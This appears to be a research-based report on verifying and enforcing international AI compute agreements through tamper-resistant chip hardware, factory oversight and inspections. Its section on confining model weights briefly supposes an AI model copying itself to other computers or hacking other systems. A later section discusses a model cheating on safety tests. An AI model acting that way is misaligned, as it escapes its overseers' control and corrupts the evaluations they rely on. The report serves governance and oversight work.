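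The secure enclosure would surround the two processors and the AI chip's memory. One design runs a fine conducting mesh through the walls and measures its electrical properties, which change if someone cuts or drills into the mesh. A battery keeps the sensors running if the owner disconnects the power. Verification may only require that tampering leave marks an inspector can find. Enforcement requires the device to disable the AI chip, perhaps with a voltage surge from capacitors, before an attacker can remove the rules. It is much less certain how well any enclosure would withstand attacks by a state's laboratories.

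The guarantee processor would install a new version of the rules only if enough of the agreed parties had signed it. If the device only verified compliance, owners could install updates whenever they liked, because each attestation would show which version of the rules it used. But if the device enforced the rules, owners would have a reason never to install an update that added restrictions. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that each operating licence specify a minimum firmware version, and that the chip stop operating if its firmware is older.

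Developers would publish the guarantee processor's design and code so that any party could look for hidden flaws. Open-source security chips such as OpenTitan could provide a starting point.

### One training run from start to finish

Suppose states cap training at 10²⁵ FLOP, and a company plans a run of about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The run would take about 17 days on 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Petrie and Aarne describe most of the steps the devices would follow.

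The company first declares which chips will take part and which of them may send data to one another. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the chips it will send data to. It then generates a random session key for its own outgoing data and sends each of those chips an encrypted copy. Only the declared chips can read the traffic, so the company can't secretly add others.

The chips switch off for long enough to clear their memory, in case a partly trained model is hidden there. When they restart, each guarantee processor gives its chip a new session number and sets the FLOP count to zero.

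The guarantee processors record a fingerprint of all the training data the company loads. An auditor can inspect the data separately, perhaps by sampling it, and sign the fingerprint to confirm that people produced the data. Without these checks, the company could disguise the results of an earlier training run as ordinary data and leave the earlier compute out of the total.

States could instead require outside data to be several months old, with a fingerprint in a public record to prove its age. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a three-month wait, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in successive runs would take at least 30 months. Small amounts of unexplained data could enter without delay, but the devices would keep a running total.

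During training, the guarantee processors must avoid counting the same work twice. If one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 more, the result represents 3,000 operations. If the second chip sends it back and the first adds 3,000 to its own 2,000, the total will wrongly be 5,000, because the first chip's work is counted twice. Each guarantee processor therefore keeps a separate count for every chip and sends the list with the data. The receiving processor keeps the higher count for each chip. For a cluster with a million chips, the list would take only about 30 megabytes.

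When the run ends, the devices add up the separate counts and find that the total is below the cap. A guarantee processor then signs a statement that the model with a certain fingerprint took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The company can give this statement to a foreign government, which checks the signature against the public keys of genuine devices and learns only that the model complied.

The procedure assumes that each guarantee processor already has an accurate count for its own chip. That count could come from the chip's performance counters, the code it receives or its power use, but each source has weaknesses. The total may also omit work whose results a chip never sends, such as failed attempts at generating examples of reasoning. This gap could be serious in reinforcement learning, where developers may discard many attempts.

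### Design choices and overheads

A FLOP count is not enough to check compliance with rules about how a developer trained a model. The devices could occasionally save copies of the chip's memory for auditors to compare with the developer's code and data, but this would expose trade secrets. They could also try to classify each job from its general pattern, with some risk of blocking legitimate work. Another option is to let developers use only approved software that makes forbidden operations impossible. Petrie and Aarne think the most promising option is for developers to declare each operation as the chip performs it and for the guarantee processor to check the declarations.

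That approach produces a lot of data. Petrie and Aarne estimate 10 kilobytes per second per chip, or about 150 terabytes for the 17-day run on 10,000 chips. A million chips would produce 10 gigabytes per second, too much for one device to store, so the guarantee processors would have to analyse the records together or summarise them as they went.

Encryption also uses computing capacity. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it takes about 75 simple operations per byte, and an H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ such operations per second. Encrypting the 128 gigabytes per second of traffic with the wider network would take about 0.5% of that capacity. Encrypting the 900 gigabytes per second between neighbouring chips would take about 3%, and encrypting all traffic to the chip's memory about 11%. These are rough calculations, and dedicated encryption circuits might be more efficient. Petrie and Aarne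 suggest that the whole system could acceptably add 1–2% to costs in typical cases, 5% if regulations require it and 20% with high-level political support.

The encryption estimates are a reason to put the guarantee processor in the network card, which connects a machine to the wider cluster. Other companies can make these cards, and Amazon already uses its own to separate customers' work. But the card doesn't handle the faster traffic between chips in the same rack. Those chips might have to share one enclosure, or the guarantee processor would need another way to check what they exchange.

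A large enclosure would be hard to maintain. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected stops. To replace a faulty chip, technicians would have to open the sealed enclosure, which would weaken the enclosure's security. Manufacturers could include spare chips, but the enclosure would still have to release up to 1,200 watts of heat from each chip without leaving an opening for an attacker.

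Petrie and Aarne estimate that new chips with a built-in flexHEG would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older hardware in frontier AI development. Adding it to existing machines could take two to four years if the parts proved easy to integrate. They divide the work into four projects: a tamper-evident enclosure, the guarantee processor, accurate records of computation, and software that checks the records against the rules. Their estimates for these projects total roughly 50 to 90 person-years, excluding the work of combining and testing the parts. They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks very unlikely.

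### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI compute on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means working systems or functional prototypes exist, and "near-term" means engineers could build the mechanism without fundamental research. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype. A "speculative" one has no clear route to being built. The table gives his ratings for the mechanisms closest to the chip and the setting where he thinks each would be most useful.

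| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Most useful setting |
|---|---|---|
| Location by signal delay | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware | Agreement between two states |
| Remote attestation | Near-term on commercial hardware; requires R&D to resist states | Agreement between two states |
| Attestation of a whole workload | Requires R&D | Domestic regulation |
| Remote shutdown by withholding a licence | Requires R&D; politically speculative | Agreement between two states |
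| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D | Multilateral treaty |
| Networking limits | Near-term outside the chip; speculative on the chip | None singled out |
| Compute metering on the chip | Requires R&D | Multilateral treaty |
| flexHEG | Requires R&D | Multilateral treaty |
| Joint approval of training runs | Speculative | Multilateral treaty |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms most needed for treaties are also the least mature, although he rates physical inspection as both deployable now and central to a treaty. The ratings are his own reading of published work, and he acknowledges that classified or company research may be further ahead. The scale is also coarse, since "Requires R&D" covers both licensing existing chips through new firmware and building an entirely new sealed device, which would take much longer.

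According to Ansari, by April 2026 nobody had manufactured either the flexHEG or Petrie's chip with thousands of off-switches, or tested them against physical attack. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that takes detailed power measurements, but it demonstrates only one of the signals that a guarantee processor might use. Secure boot, signed reports, performance counters and fast encryption are in commercial use, but nobody has tested them combined in a sealed device that can check a large training run.

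Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, group enforcement measures by three aims: keeping monitored chips from being used to break an agreement, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. On-chip checks, networking limits, off-switches and firmware licences serve the first aim. Koopmanschap and Barten think states could achieve it even if those mechanisms left some doubt, because inspectors could cut the power to an entire facility. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous training comes to need less compute.

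On their view, immature hardware is less of an obstacle than it is on Ansari's. Seven of the eight proposals they compare include on-site inspectors, while only four include checks on the chip. They say better hardware would mainly let permitted work continue and reduce the cost of monitoring, which could make governments more willing to join. However, their analysis leaves out sovereignty, and inspectors with continuous access to the chips could see much of what a flexHEG would keep secret.

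## Verification and enforcement compared

### Proof and prevention

A flexHEG could verify compliance or enforce it with much the same parts. In verification, it signs statements about what its owner has computed but does not restrict what the owner can compute. In enforcement, it blocks computations that break a rule. If states capped training at 10²⁵ FLOP, a company with verifying devices could still train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but it could not get a signed statement that the model was under the cap. Enforcing devices would stop the run at 10²⁵ FLOP.

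Verification needs the owner's cooperation. As Aarne and Petrie describe it, the owner always knows what it is proving and can decline, for example if the demand is illegal. Other states can still draw conclusions from a refusal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the research organisation RAND, notes that a treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate as a presumed violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

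When verification finds a breach, somebody has to respond. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear material but leaves penalties to governments, mainly by reporting apparent breaches to the UN Security Council. For AI, Baker and colleagues list responses ranging from sanctions and export controls to cyber or military attack. Other states could also stop complying themselves. None of these responses deters a government that thinks a powerful model is worth the penalty.

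Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, argue that the hardware should prevent violations, because a catastrophe could make later penalties pointless. Ammann also co-wrote the flexHEG reports. Prevention works only if a program can recognise a dangerous computation before it finishes, which Aarne and Petrie think may not be entirely feasible. They suggest a compromise in which chips block a few kinds of training outright, while developers of other powerful models share attested test results for people to judge.

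Enforcement can work through a ruleset, which binds every user equally and predictably, or through a discretionary power, which lets some authority restrict particular users' chips, for instance by refusing to renew their operating licences. A training cap in a ruleset would stop an American company and a Chinese one at the same point, whereas a licensing authority could stop one and let the other continue. Some discretionary powers are less selective. If chips worked only within a certain distance of an approved server, the server's owner could shut down every chip in an area but could not single out one user there.

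### Chosen data centres or all new chips

States could deploy flexHEGs in chosen data centres, such as those that train the most powerful models. Aarne and Petrie call this targeted deployment. In a comprehensive deployment, all new data-centre AI chips would have flexHEGs. The table shows what each combination could do about loss of control, assuming the devices work.

| | Verification | Enforcement |
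|---|---|---|
| **Targeted** | Shows how developers trained and tested models at the chosen sites. Leaves open what happens elsewhere. | Blocks forbidden work at the chosen sites and can keep model weights there. Leaves owners free to use other chips. |
| **Comprehensive** | Lets nearly all users of data-centre chips show that they keep to the norms. Leaves open hidden chips and owners who refuse to give proof. | Makes even stolen or smuggled chips refuse forbidden work. Leaves open older chips, successful tampering and norms that a device cannot apply. |

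Targeted verification can support some claims about what a developer has not done. If the devices account for nearly all the work at a site, their records show that no large forbidden run took place there. Observers could also try to match every publicly available model to an attested training run. A model without a match would suggest secret training. Aarne and Petrie think this might satisfy some countries, since companies are unlikely to spend enormous sums on a model they cannot release. Matching is less reassuring about a government, or about a developer that wants the model for its own research.

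Enforcement at the same sites adds little against a determined state. Suppose a government has 50,000 flexHEG chips and 50,000 ordinary ones. If it decides to break the training cap, it can use the ordinary chips, and enforcement on the flexHEG chips only makes the run slower. Targeted enforcement is more useful for short-term promises. An attestation covers only the past, but an owner could set its devices to block large training runs for the next six months. Its rivals would then know that those chips, at least, could not be used in a sudden race.

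Comprehensive verification would shrink the pool of ordinary chips that a government could turn to. Most users would only need to prove something simple, such as that they were running no AI or only small jobs. Reaching that point would take years, because the requirement would apply only to new chips and the old ones would keep working. A state could also hide some of its new chips and provide no proof for them.

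Comprehensive enforcement handles hidden chips better than verification does, because the rules apply wherever the chip is. In theory, states could stop tracking who owned each chip, but Aarne and Petrie expect some tracking and inspection to continue because a state might defeat the enclosure. Defeating it would be particularly dangerous under a ruleset, since a state that secretly unlocked its own chips would leave its rivals bound by the rules. Under verification, the rivals could abandon the limits as soon as they noticed.

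### Confining model weights

The most valuable use of targeted enforcement may be to keep a powerful model from leaving the devices that states can check. The guarantee processors would already encrypt everything that leaves an enclosure, so states could restrict the keys to the weights to approved devices. The model could move between approved data centres, but a copy on any other machine would be unreadable. Aarne and Petrie describe this as a logical wall around the trusted devices.

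Such a wall would address a weakness in training caps. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without supervision, or retrain it to remove its safeguards, on a cluster too small for anyone to notice. If the weights never left the approved devices, the rules on supervision would apply to every copy. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse list a related policy of requiring developers to encrypt exported weights.

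Encryption can confine a model to approved devices only if the model has been protected from the start. Any unencrypted copy made earlier would remain unprotected, so training would have to take place on approved devices too. Aarne and Petrie warn that an attacker might need to compromise only one device to extract a model. States would also need other evidence that nobody was training an equally powerful model on unapproved devices.

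Confinement could help if a model tried to copy itself to other computers, since the copy would not run there. However, the model could still do harm through its permitted connections, for example by breaking into another company's systems without moving its weights.

### What a state must reveal

A state that intends to keep an arms control agreement may still refuse the inspections that would prove its compliance. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is why most attempts at arms control fail. An agreement must be transparent enough for the monitoring state to detect cheating, but secure enough that what it learns does not give it too great a military advantage over the inspected state. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

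They use a model of bargaining between two states, one of which may arm in secret. If it allows no inspections, a deal can hold only when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates for the two states together, which is the most the cheater can lose. G is what the cheater would gain by arming successfully, k is the cost of trying, and δ discounts future gains and losses.

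For illustration, let λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 60 and k = 1, and ignore discounting. Cheating is worth 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5. If the chance of detection is 10%, the expected loss is 1.9, so the state cheats. At 50%, the expected loss is 5.5 and the deal can hold. The formula assumes that everyone learns immediately when a secret programme succeeds. Immediate discovery is less likely for an AI model than for a fleet of battleships, so an AI agreement might need better detection than the formula implies.

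Inspections improve detection, but they can also show a rival where to strike. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

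The same trade-off applies to AI, where an inspector could leave with a developer's technology. Privacy-preserving verification is meant to give the inspector an answer without revealing the secrets behind it. One existing method is confidential computing, a security feature of some recent chips. The developer supplies an encrypted model, and the inspector supplies encrypted test questions. Both sides first review the program that will run the test. The chip runs only that program, without showing either side the other's material, and signs the result. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy technology.

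A pass or fail is a single bit of information. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 1.6 trillion bits, so even a million test results would amount to less than a millionth of that. But if a model fails a test because it is too good at hacking, a rival can learn from that one bit that the model's owner has a powerful cyber weapon.

Some facts are also hard to keep private. States need at least a rough idea of how many AI chips a rival has, and may need to know where they are. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says the trade-off between verification and secrecy is sharpest when such basic information could reveal other secrets. Baker and colleagues are less concerned about disclosing locations, because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

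It is uncertain whether the privacy technology would withstand a hostile government. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks that confidential computing is unlikely to be secure against all state-level attacks. It also reports that experts disagree widely about hardware verification between states. Optimists estimate that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while pessimists think it is impossible. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse mention zero-knowledge proofs, which mathematically prove a statement without revealing anything else, but say that these still require too much computation for most AI work.

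### A military data centre

A military might train models in an isolated data centre and release only a short signed statement that every model trained there stayed under the cap. Aarne and Petrie suggest that verifying such sites could matter even more than verifying commercial ones.

Before relying on the statement, a rival would want to know that nobody had opened the enclosures. Inspectors might have to visit the site, or the military might have to hand over a random sample of devices, wiped of secrets, for examination elsewhere. The statement also wouldn't show whether the military had a second data centre.

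A ruleset would reduce the need for reports, but a military would have to accept limits it could not lift by itself. A discretionary power would be even harder to accept, because a rival that controlled the licences could shut down the military's chips during a war. Verification is therefore the easiest arrangement for a military to join, but also the easiest to abandon, since the military could stop providing statements on the day a war began.

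### A batch of lost chips

Suppose a state has a million flexHEG chips and reports that 10,000 have disappeared in transit. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each, the missing chips could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days. A thief may have them, or the government may have moved them to a secret data centre. Aarne and Petrie call this the missing chips problem.

If the devices only verify, rivals get no proof of what a missing chip is doing, whether it was stolen or diverted. They would have to judge a reported loss by how often chips normally go missing. A loss of 1% would look suspicious if the usual rate were 0.01%, but if real losses were frequent, a government could easily hide a diversion among them. Better tracking would help, as would requiring failed chips to be sent to a trusted facility for destruction.

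Under a ruleset, the cap would still limit the missing chips unless someone defeated their enclosures. A secret government laboratory would be well placed to try. With discretionary enforcement, the licensing authority could refuse to renew the chips' licences and prove to the other states that it had done so. If the licences had three months left, the chips could still perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP before they stopped.

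Baker and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which each state licenses its own chips through a few designated devices and its rivals monitor all communication with those devices. The rivals would notice if the missing chips were still getting licences, but they could not shut anything down.

None of these measures would reach existing chips that lack such features. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, 15.7 million of which Epoch could trace to the companies that own them. Some of the rest belong to smaller known companies, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

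### A warning that rivals can believe

If a developer warned that its model had been cheating on safety tests, verifiable records could help convince rivals, whereas blocking computations would not. However, the devices would need to have been recording before the incident, because the developer could stage the behaviour if recording began afterwards.

Good records could show that a model with a certain fingerprint received certain inputs and produced certain outputs. They could also show how often this happened, provided the developer could not leave anything out of the records. The frequency matters because cheating in one test in a million would call for a different response from cheating in one in ten.

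Genuine records would not show why the model cheated. A developer that wanted to frighten its rivals could train a model to misbehave and then record the misbehavior accurately. To show it had not done this, a developer might also have to prove facts about its training data, which could expose more of its methods. It could instead let foreign experts question the model in situations they choose, but they might learn more about the model's abilities than the developer would like.

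### Evidence from outside the chip

Baker and colleagues would avoid relying on any single kind of device. They consider rules for work that uses thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. In their scheme, the verifier must confirm that developers did the work they declared, that this work followed the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no large data centres were hidden.

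A cheater would look for the weakest check. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a violation in a known data centre but only a 40% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the cheater would build a hidden one. Better chips in the known data centre would not improve the chance of finding it. A second, independent detection method, also with a 40% chance of success, would raise that chance to 64%.

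The paper therefore proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four checks. One uses security features built into the AI chips. Another uses network taps, which read the data passing between chips. Baker and colleagues place the flexHEG in this group because its guarantee processor is separate from the AI chip. A third uses sensors that measure things like electrical power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies.

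The sensor layer could work with chips that have no trustworthy security features. A developer would declare its training run and save copies of the model during it. The verifier would pick random stretches of the run, repeat them on computers it trusted, and check that it got roughly the same results. It would then use the power readings to check whether the declared work accounted for everything the data centre had done. But the readings would be imprecise, and an error of 5% at a site with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000, enough for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about two months.

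People who work on a model can also provide evidence by reporting violations. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be about a 94% chance that at least one did. For a carefully chosen team of 20, the chance would be 18%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why Baker and colleagues call the reliability of this approach unclear. Baker and colleagues also expect the approach to weaken as AI systems take over work that now needs large teams.

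The layers may not be fully independent, since a government that can intimidate its engineers may also be able to tamper with its sensors. Baker and colleagues emphasise the opposite effect, that tampering requires people, any of whom might reveal it. Both could be true, depending on how much control the government has over its staff.

Compared with a flexHEG, this approach depends less on one perfect device, and states could start the interviews and whistleblower programmes with relatively little preparation. It would be worse at policing small-scale use of a powerful model, because few people would be involved and the computation could fall within the sensors' margin of error. Most of the layers only verify compliance, so governments would still have to agree on how to respond to a violation. Baker and colleagues include chips and servers that block forbidden work, but only as one way of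 dealing with hidden data centres, and they would require several parties to approve any enforcement action.

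## Making a device that rival states can trust

Rival states cannot find an impartial inspector, so Petrie and colleagues propose using the flexHEG instead. The states would then have to trust the people who design and build the device.

### What each state has to believe

Suppose a Chinese company trains a model on flexHEG devices and sends the American government a signed statement that the model is under the training cap. Both sides need to know that the device does what its designers claim. The company also needs to know that nobody has built in a hidden way to read its data or switch off its chips. The American government needs to know that the company, perhaps with the Chinese state's help, has not altered the device to sign false statements.

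O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that chip security has usually protected a chip's user from outsiders, whereas here the user may be the attacker. Baker and colleagues point out that a government could also direct the chip's designer, its manufacturer and the data centre's operator to help deceive a foreign verifier, who could therefore rely on none of them. Many of the computer-security experts they interviewed said this differed from the threats they usually plan for.

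*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars on defeating verification. By comparison, Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024, with another $2–10 million expected for hardware-enabled mechanisms after that.

### Three routes to a design

The quickest way to make such a device is to adapt security hardware that companies already sell. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to begin with an interim standard based on such hardware, but they doubt that commercial products would be good enough in the long run. Chip companies hurry to release products before their competitors do, which leaves less time for security testing, and most buyers cannot judge how secure the products are. The security features may also depend so heavily on a manufacturer's other technology that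 governments could not require its competitors to copy them.

Adapting a chip also takes early planning, because features such as attestation and tamper protection can't be added after the design goes to the factory. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets out protections against attackers as capable as nation states, advises buyers to specify these features while the chip's architecture is still being worked out.

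Anyone can study an open-source design, which avoids some of these problems, but reviewers can miss a weakness planted on purpose. Some people have speculated that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, whose specifications were public. Aarne and Petrie would ask the designers to justify every choice to an international review, though they accept that a very suspicious state might still reject a design it did not help create.

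Such a state might prefer to design the device jointly with its rivals. If one side's engineers wanted an unusual circuit, they would have to justify it to people looking for a trick. The group could then choose a design that no major participant found suspicious. It could also plan from the start for attacks by governments, which few commercial designers do. The main drawback is that joint design would take longer. It might also reveal how each country protects its secret hardware, so some governments could refuse to take part.

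States that cannot work together could each supply part of the device. For example, it could contain two guarantee processors built to the same specification, one from each of two rival blocs. Both would check the same computation, and the device would lock if their answers differed. A cheater would need a flaw in both processors to get a false statement signed. Countries outside the two blocs could also trust the device if they believed the blocs were not colluding. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this duplication might raise the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10%, which they think would be tolerable.

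Duplication has its own weaknesses. The part that compares the two answers needs an enclosure that both blocs trust, perhaps one bloc's casing inside the other's. Either bloc could also sabotage the other's chips by making its own processor disagree. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and accepting the majority's answer, but two hostile blocs may struggle to agree on a third manufacturer. Even when the answers match, a processor could still be leaking the owner's secrets.

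Alternatively, each bloc could make the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want them to be as strong as possible. Aarne and Petrie think this could work for the enclosures but probably not for the guarantee processor. A bloc that made its rival's processors could hide a flaw in the licensing system and use it to restrict the rival's chips.

### Why the logic is easier to check than the casing

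Aarne and Petrie think states could use existing designs for the device's software and processor logic, but may need to collaborate closely on a new design for its enclosure.

A processor's logic is a set of exact instructions for turning inputs into outputs. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that it meets its specification for every possible input, a method called formal verification. Testing cannot do this because a circuit that takes in two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, too many to try one by one. Each state could check the proof on its own computers without trusting whoever wrote it.

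Formal verification takes a lot of work, and the proof is only as good as the specification. This is a strong reason to keep the guarantee processor and its software small. Baker and colleagues mention that Linux, a widely used operating system, has millions of lines of code, and that people found more than 1,000 security vulnerabilities in it in a few years. Some programs that keep different users' work separate on one machine have only tens of thousands of lines.

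A proof about a chip's design does not show that the factory followed that design. To check, inspectors could take a chip apart layer by layer, scan each layer with an electron microscope and compare the images with the agreed layout. They would also have to confirm that the layout matched the logic in the proof. Chip companies already use similar methods to investigate faults and patent disputes. Modern chips have up to 100 layers, so Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by examining different layers on separate copies of the chip, or by scanning only the security components. They still list matching a scanned chip to its design as an open research problem.

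Petrie and Aarne suggest that the guarantee processor could instead be a chip whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. Its regular structure might make unauthorised additions easier to spot. Engineers could also choose among many equivalent configurations, so it would be hard for the manufacturer to plant a flaw that worked in all of them.

There is no comparable proof for an enclosure. It has to withstand any tool an attacker might bring, including tools its designers have never seen, so the designers have to rely largely on experts trying to break it. Makers of secure hardware also tend to keep their methods secret. In a 2025 report, Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American standard for cryptographic hardware, and found little public information about how those devices resist tampering.

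### How well enclosures resist a state

Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though they find the cost per device hard to estimate.

O'Gara and colleagues are also cautious. Their paper grew out of an August 2024 workshop that included academic specialists in hardware security. They report that existing protections have had little testing on the powerful chips used for AI. Much of the published research concerns low-power devices such as smart cards, which give off far less heat. They conclude that adapting the protections may take substantial work and treat security against states as a research goal. Petrie co-wrote the paper, so it is not fully independent of the flexHEG proposal, but most of the other co-authors are university researchers.

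The paper calls a device "tamper-proof" only if no relevant attacker has the ability and budget to defeat it. A "tamper-resistant" device is too expensive for only some of them to defeat. Petrie and Aarne judge the best current enclosures to be only tamper-resistant.

A high cost per device protects better against violations that need many devices than against those that need only one. Suppose it costs $1 million to defeat each enclosure. At the working speed used earlier, a secret training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 3,000 devices about 96 days, and unlocking them would cost $3 billion. Taking a finished model's weights out of the system might require unlocking only one device for $1 million, which any major government could afford. The $3 billion cost could also fall if attackers got faster with practice. But O'Gara and colleagues note that companies replace AI chips every few years, so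 attackers might have to start again if each new generation fixed the known flaws.

### Watching the factory

A dishonest manufacturer could also build a weakness into the device, so Aarne and Petrie want rival states to oversee production. Factory machines could be locked to the agreed design, and any change would need approval from a representative of the international body. Each major bloc could keep an observer on site, and cameras would cover the production lines. Finished guarantee processors would go to randomly chosen test centres not run by the manufacturer, and would travel between sites in tamper-evident packaging.

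The devices' private keys need protection too, including from a manufacturer that might keep copies. Baker and colleagues want a secure way to create the keys and a way to cancel stolen ones. They also warn that manufacturers often make a chip's earliest startup code unchangeable, so an update may not be able to repair a flaw in it.

As a last check, inspectors would take a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. They would test how the devices behave, confirm that tampering disables them, and scan at least some of the chips in detail. At the 2025 price of an H100, sacrificing 1,000 chips from a batch of a million would cost about $31 million.

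The chance of catching a cheater depends on how many devices the cheater has compromised. If inspectors examine a fraction p of all devices, any one compromised device has a chance of 1 − p of escaping. If there are n of them, the chance that all escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this formula to a sample of one in 1,000. It also shows how long the compromised devices would need for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

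| Compromised devices | Chance of catching at least one | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | About 790 years |
| 100 | 9.5% | About 8 years |
| 1,000 | 63% | About 290 days |
| 3,000 | 95% | About 96 days |

Sampling is therefore a good deterrent to large-scale secret training. A cheater with enough devices to finish the run in three months would almost certainly be caught, and using few enough to escape notice would make the run take years. These figures assume that inspectors always recognise a compromised device when they examine it. If they recognised only half, the chance of catching a cheater with 1,000 devices would fall from 63% to 39%.

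Sampling would do little to deter someone who wanted to steal a model's weights, because one compromised device might be enough. A larger sample would not solve the problem, because inspectors would have to examine 95% of production to have a 95% chance of finding a single compromised device. Even if there were 100 compromised devices, inspectors would have to examine about 3% of production, or 30,000 devices in a million, to have the same chance of finding at least one.

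Random allocation helps a little more. Aarne and Petrie propose giving each customer as random a selection of devices as possible, so that a cheater could not arrange to buy a compromised batch. If a country bought 5% of all devices, it would have a 5% chance of receiving any particular compromised device. But if it had compromised 20 devices, it would have a 64% chance of receiving at least one, while sampling would have only a 2% chance of exposing the scheme.

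Aarne and Petrie expect that, with all these layers in place, attackers would find it easier to compromise devices in some other way, but the plan has not yet been tried. To test it, they would reward outside groups, including intelligence agencies, for getting compromised devices through. They would also publish the oversight procedures. Participating states are the most likely attackers and would know the procedures anyway, so secrecy would mainly hinder independent reviewers. Baker and colleagues lean towards publishing some details of verification and withholding others, so that a cheater could not prepare for every check. States could combine the two approaches by publishing the common procedures and keeping some of their own tests secret.

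### Inspecting installed devices

The factory checks would not stop an owner from tampering with a device after delivery. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose a register of devices and random visits to the places where they are installed. Inspectors would check that each device was still with its registered owner and that its enclosure was intact.

By the same sampling formula, inspectors who examined 1% of a data centre's devices each year would have a 63% chance of finding at least one opened enclosure if there were 100, but only a 1% chance if there were just one.

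Inspectors could use other evidence to decide where to look. Each device could log when it was switched on and off, and owners would have to explain any gaps. Tamper-resistant cameras could watch the racks without revealing what the chips were computing. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that each device regularly send a signal that all is well, so that inspectors could investigate any device that stopped sending it. These measures would improve the chance of catching an owner who opened just one device.

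Even a prompt inspection might come too late if the owner had already copied a model's weights. To prevent that, the enclosure would have to detect the intrusion and destroy its keys in time. States would find this part of the design the hardest to check in advance.

### What nuclear inspections achieved

Rival states have trusted inspection equipment before. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), experts developed a detector for the treaty that could distinguish missile types by the neutrons they emitted, with little disruption to the inspected sites.

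Each side also had to be sure that the other had not rigged the equipment. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the inspected country typically escorted the inspectors, supplied some of their equipment and examined the rest for signs of espionage. The inspectors could then test the equipment on reference materials to check for sabotage, so they didn't have to trust the country that supplied it.

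The International Atomic Energy Agency uses seals and cameras for a similar purpose. If a seal is intact and the camera shows that nobody has touched a container, inspectors can rely on their earlier measurement of its contents. They also measure random samples, aiming for a 90–95% chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive material. The agency's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022.

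The closest precedent for observers in chip factories is the monitoring of missile assembly plants. At three current or former plants, the United States and the Soviet Union posted teams of 30 monitors to live nearby and check everything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned missile. Negotiators left this arrangement out of the later New START treaty, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful. Chips would be harder to monitor this way, since a person can carry one out in a pocket.

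Baker found no known major failures in the strongest systems for detecting the spread of nuclear weapons, breaches of limits on American and Russian arsenals, and nuclear tests. But there were few known attempts to cheat, and undetected violations would not appear in the record. Earlier, weaker systems did fail. In the early 1990s, Iraq came close to making nuclear weapons at secret sites while the IAEA was inspecting the sites it had declared.

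These systems took decades to develop. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to arms limits that they would check with satellites and other remote methods, because Soviet leaders feared inspectors would spy. They accepted regular inspections of each other's missile sites only in the 1987 treaty. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons opened for signature in 1968, but governments gave the IAEA much stronger powers to look for secret sites only after the discoveries in Iraq. Each of the strongest systems replaced a weaker one, and Baker recommends starting AI verification the same way, with an incomplete system that states could quickly extend.

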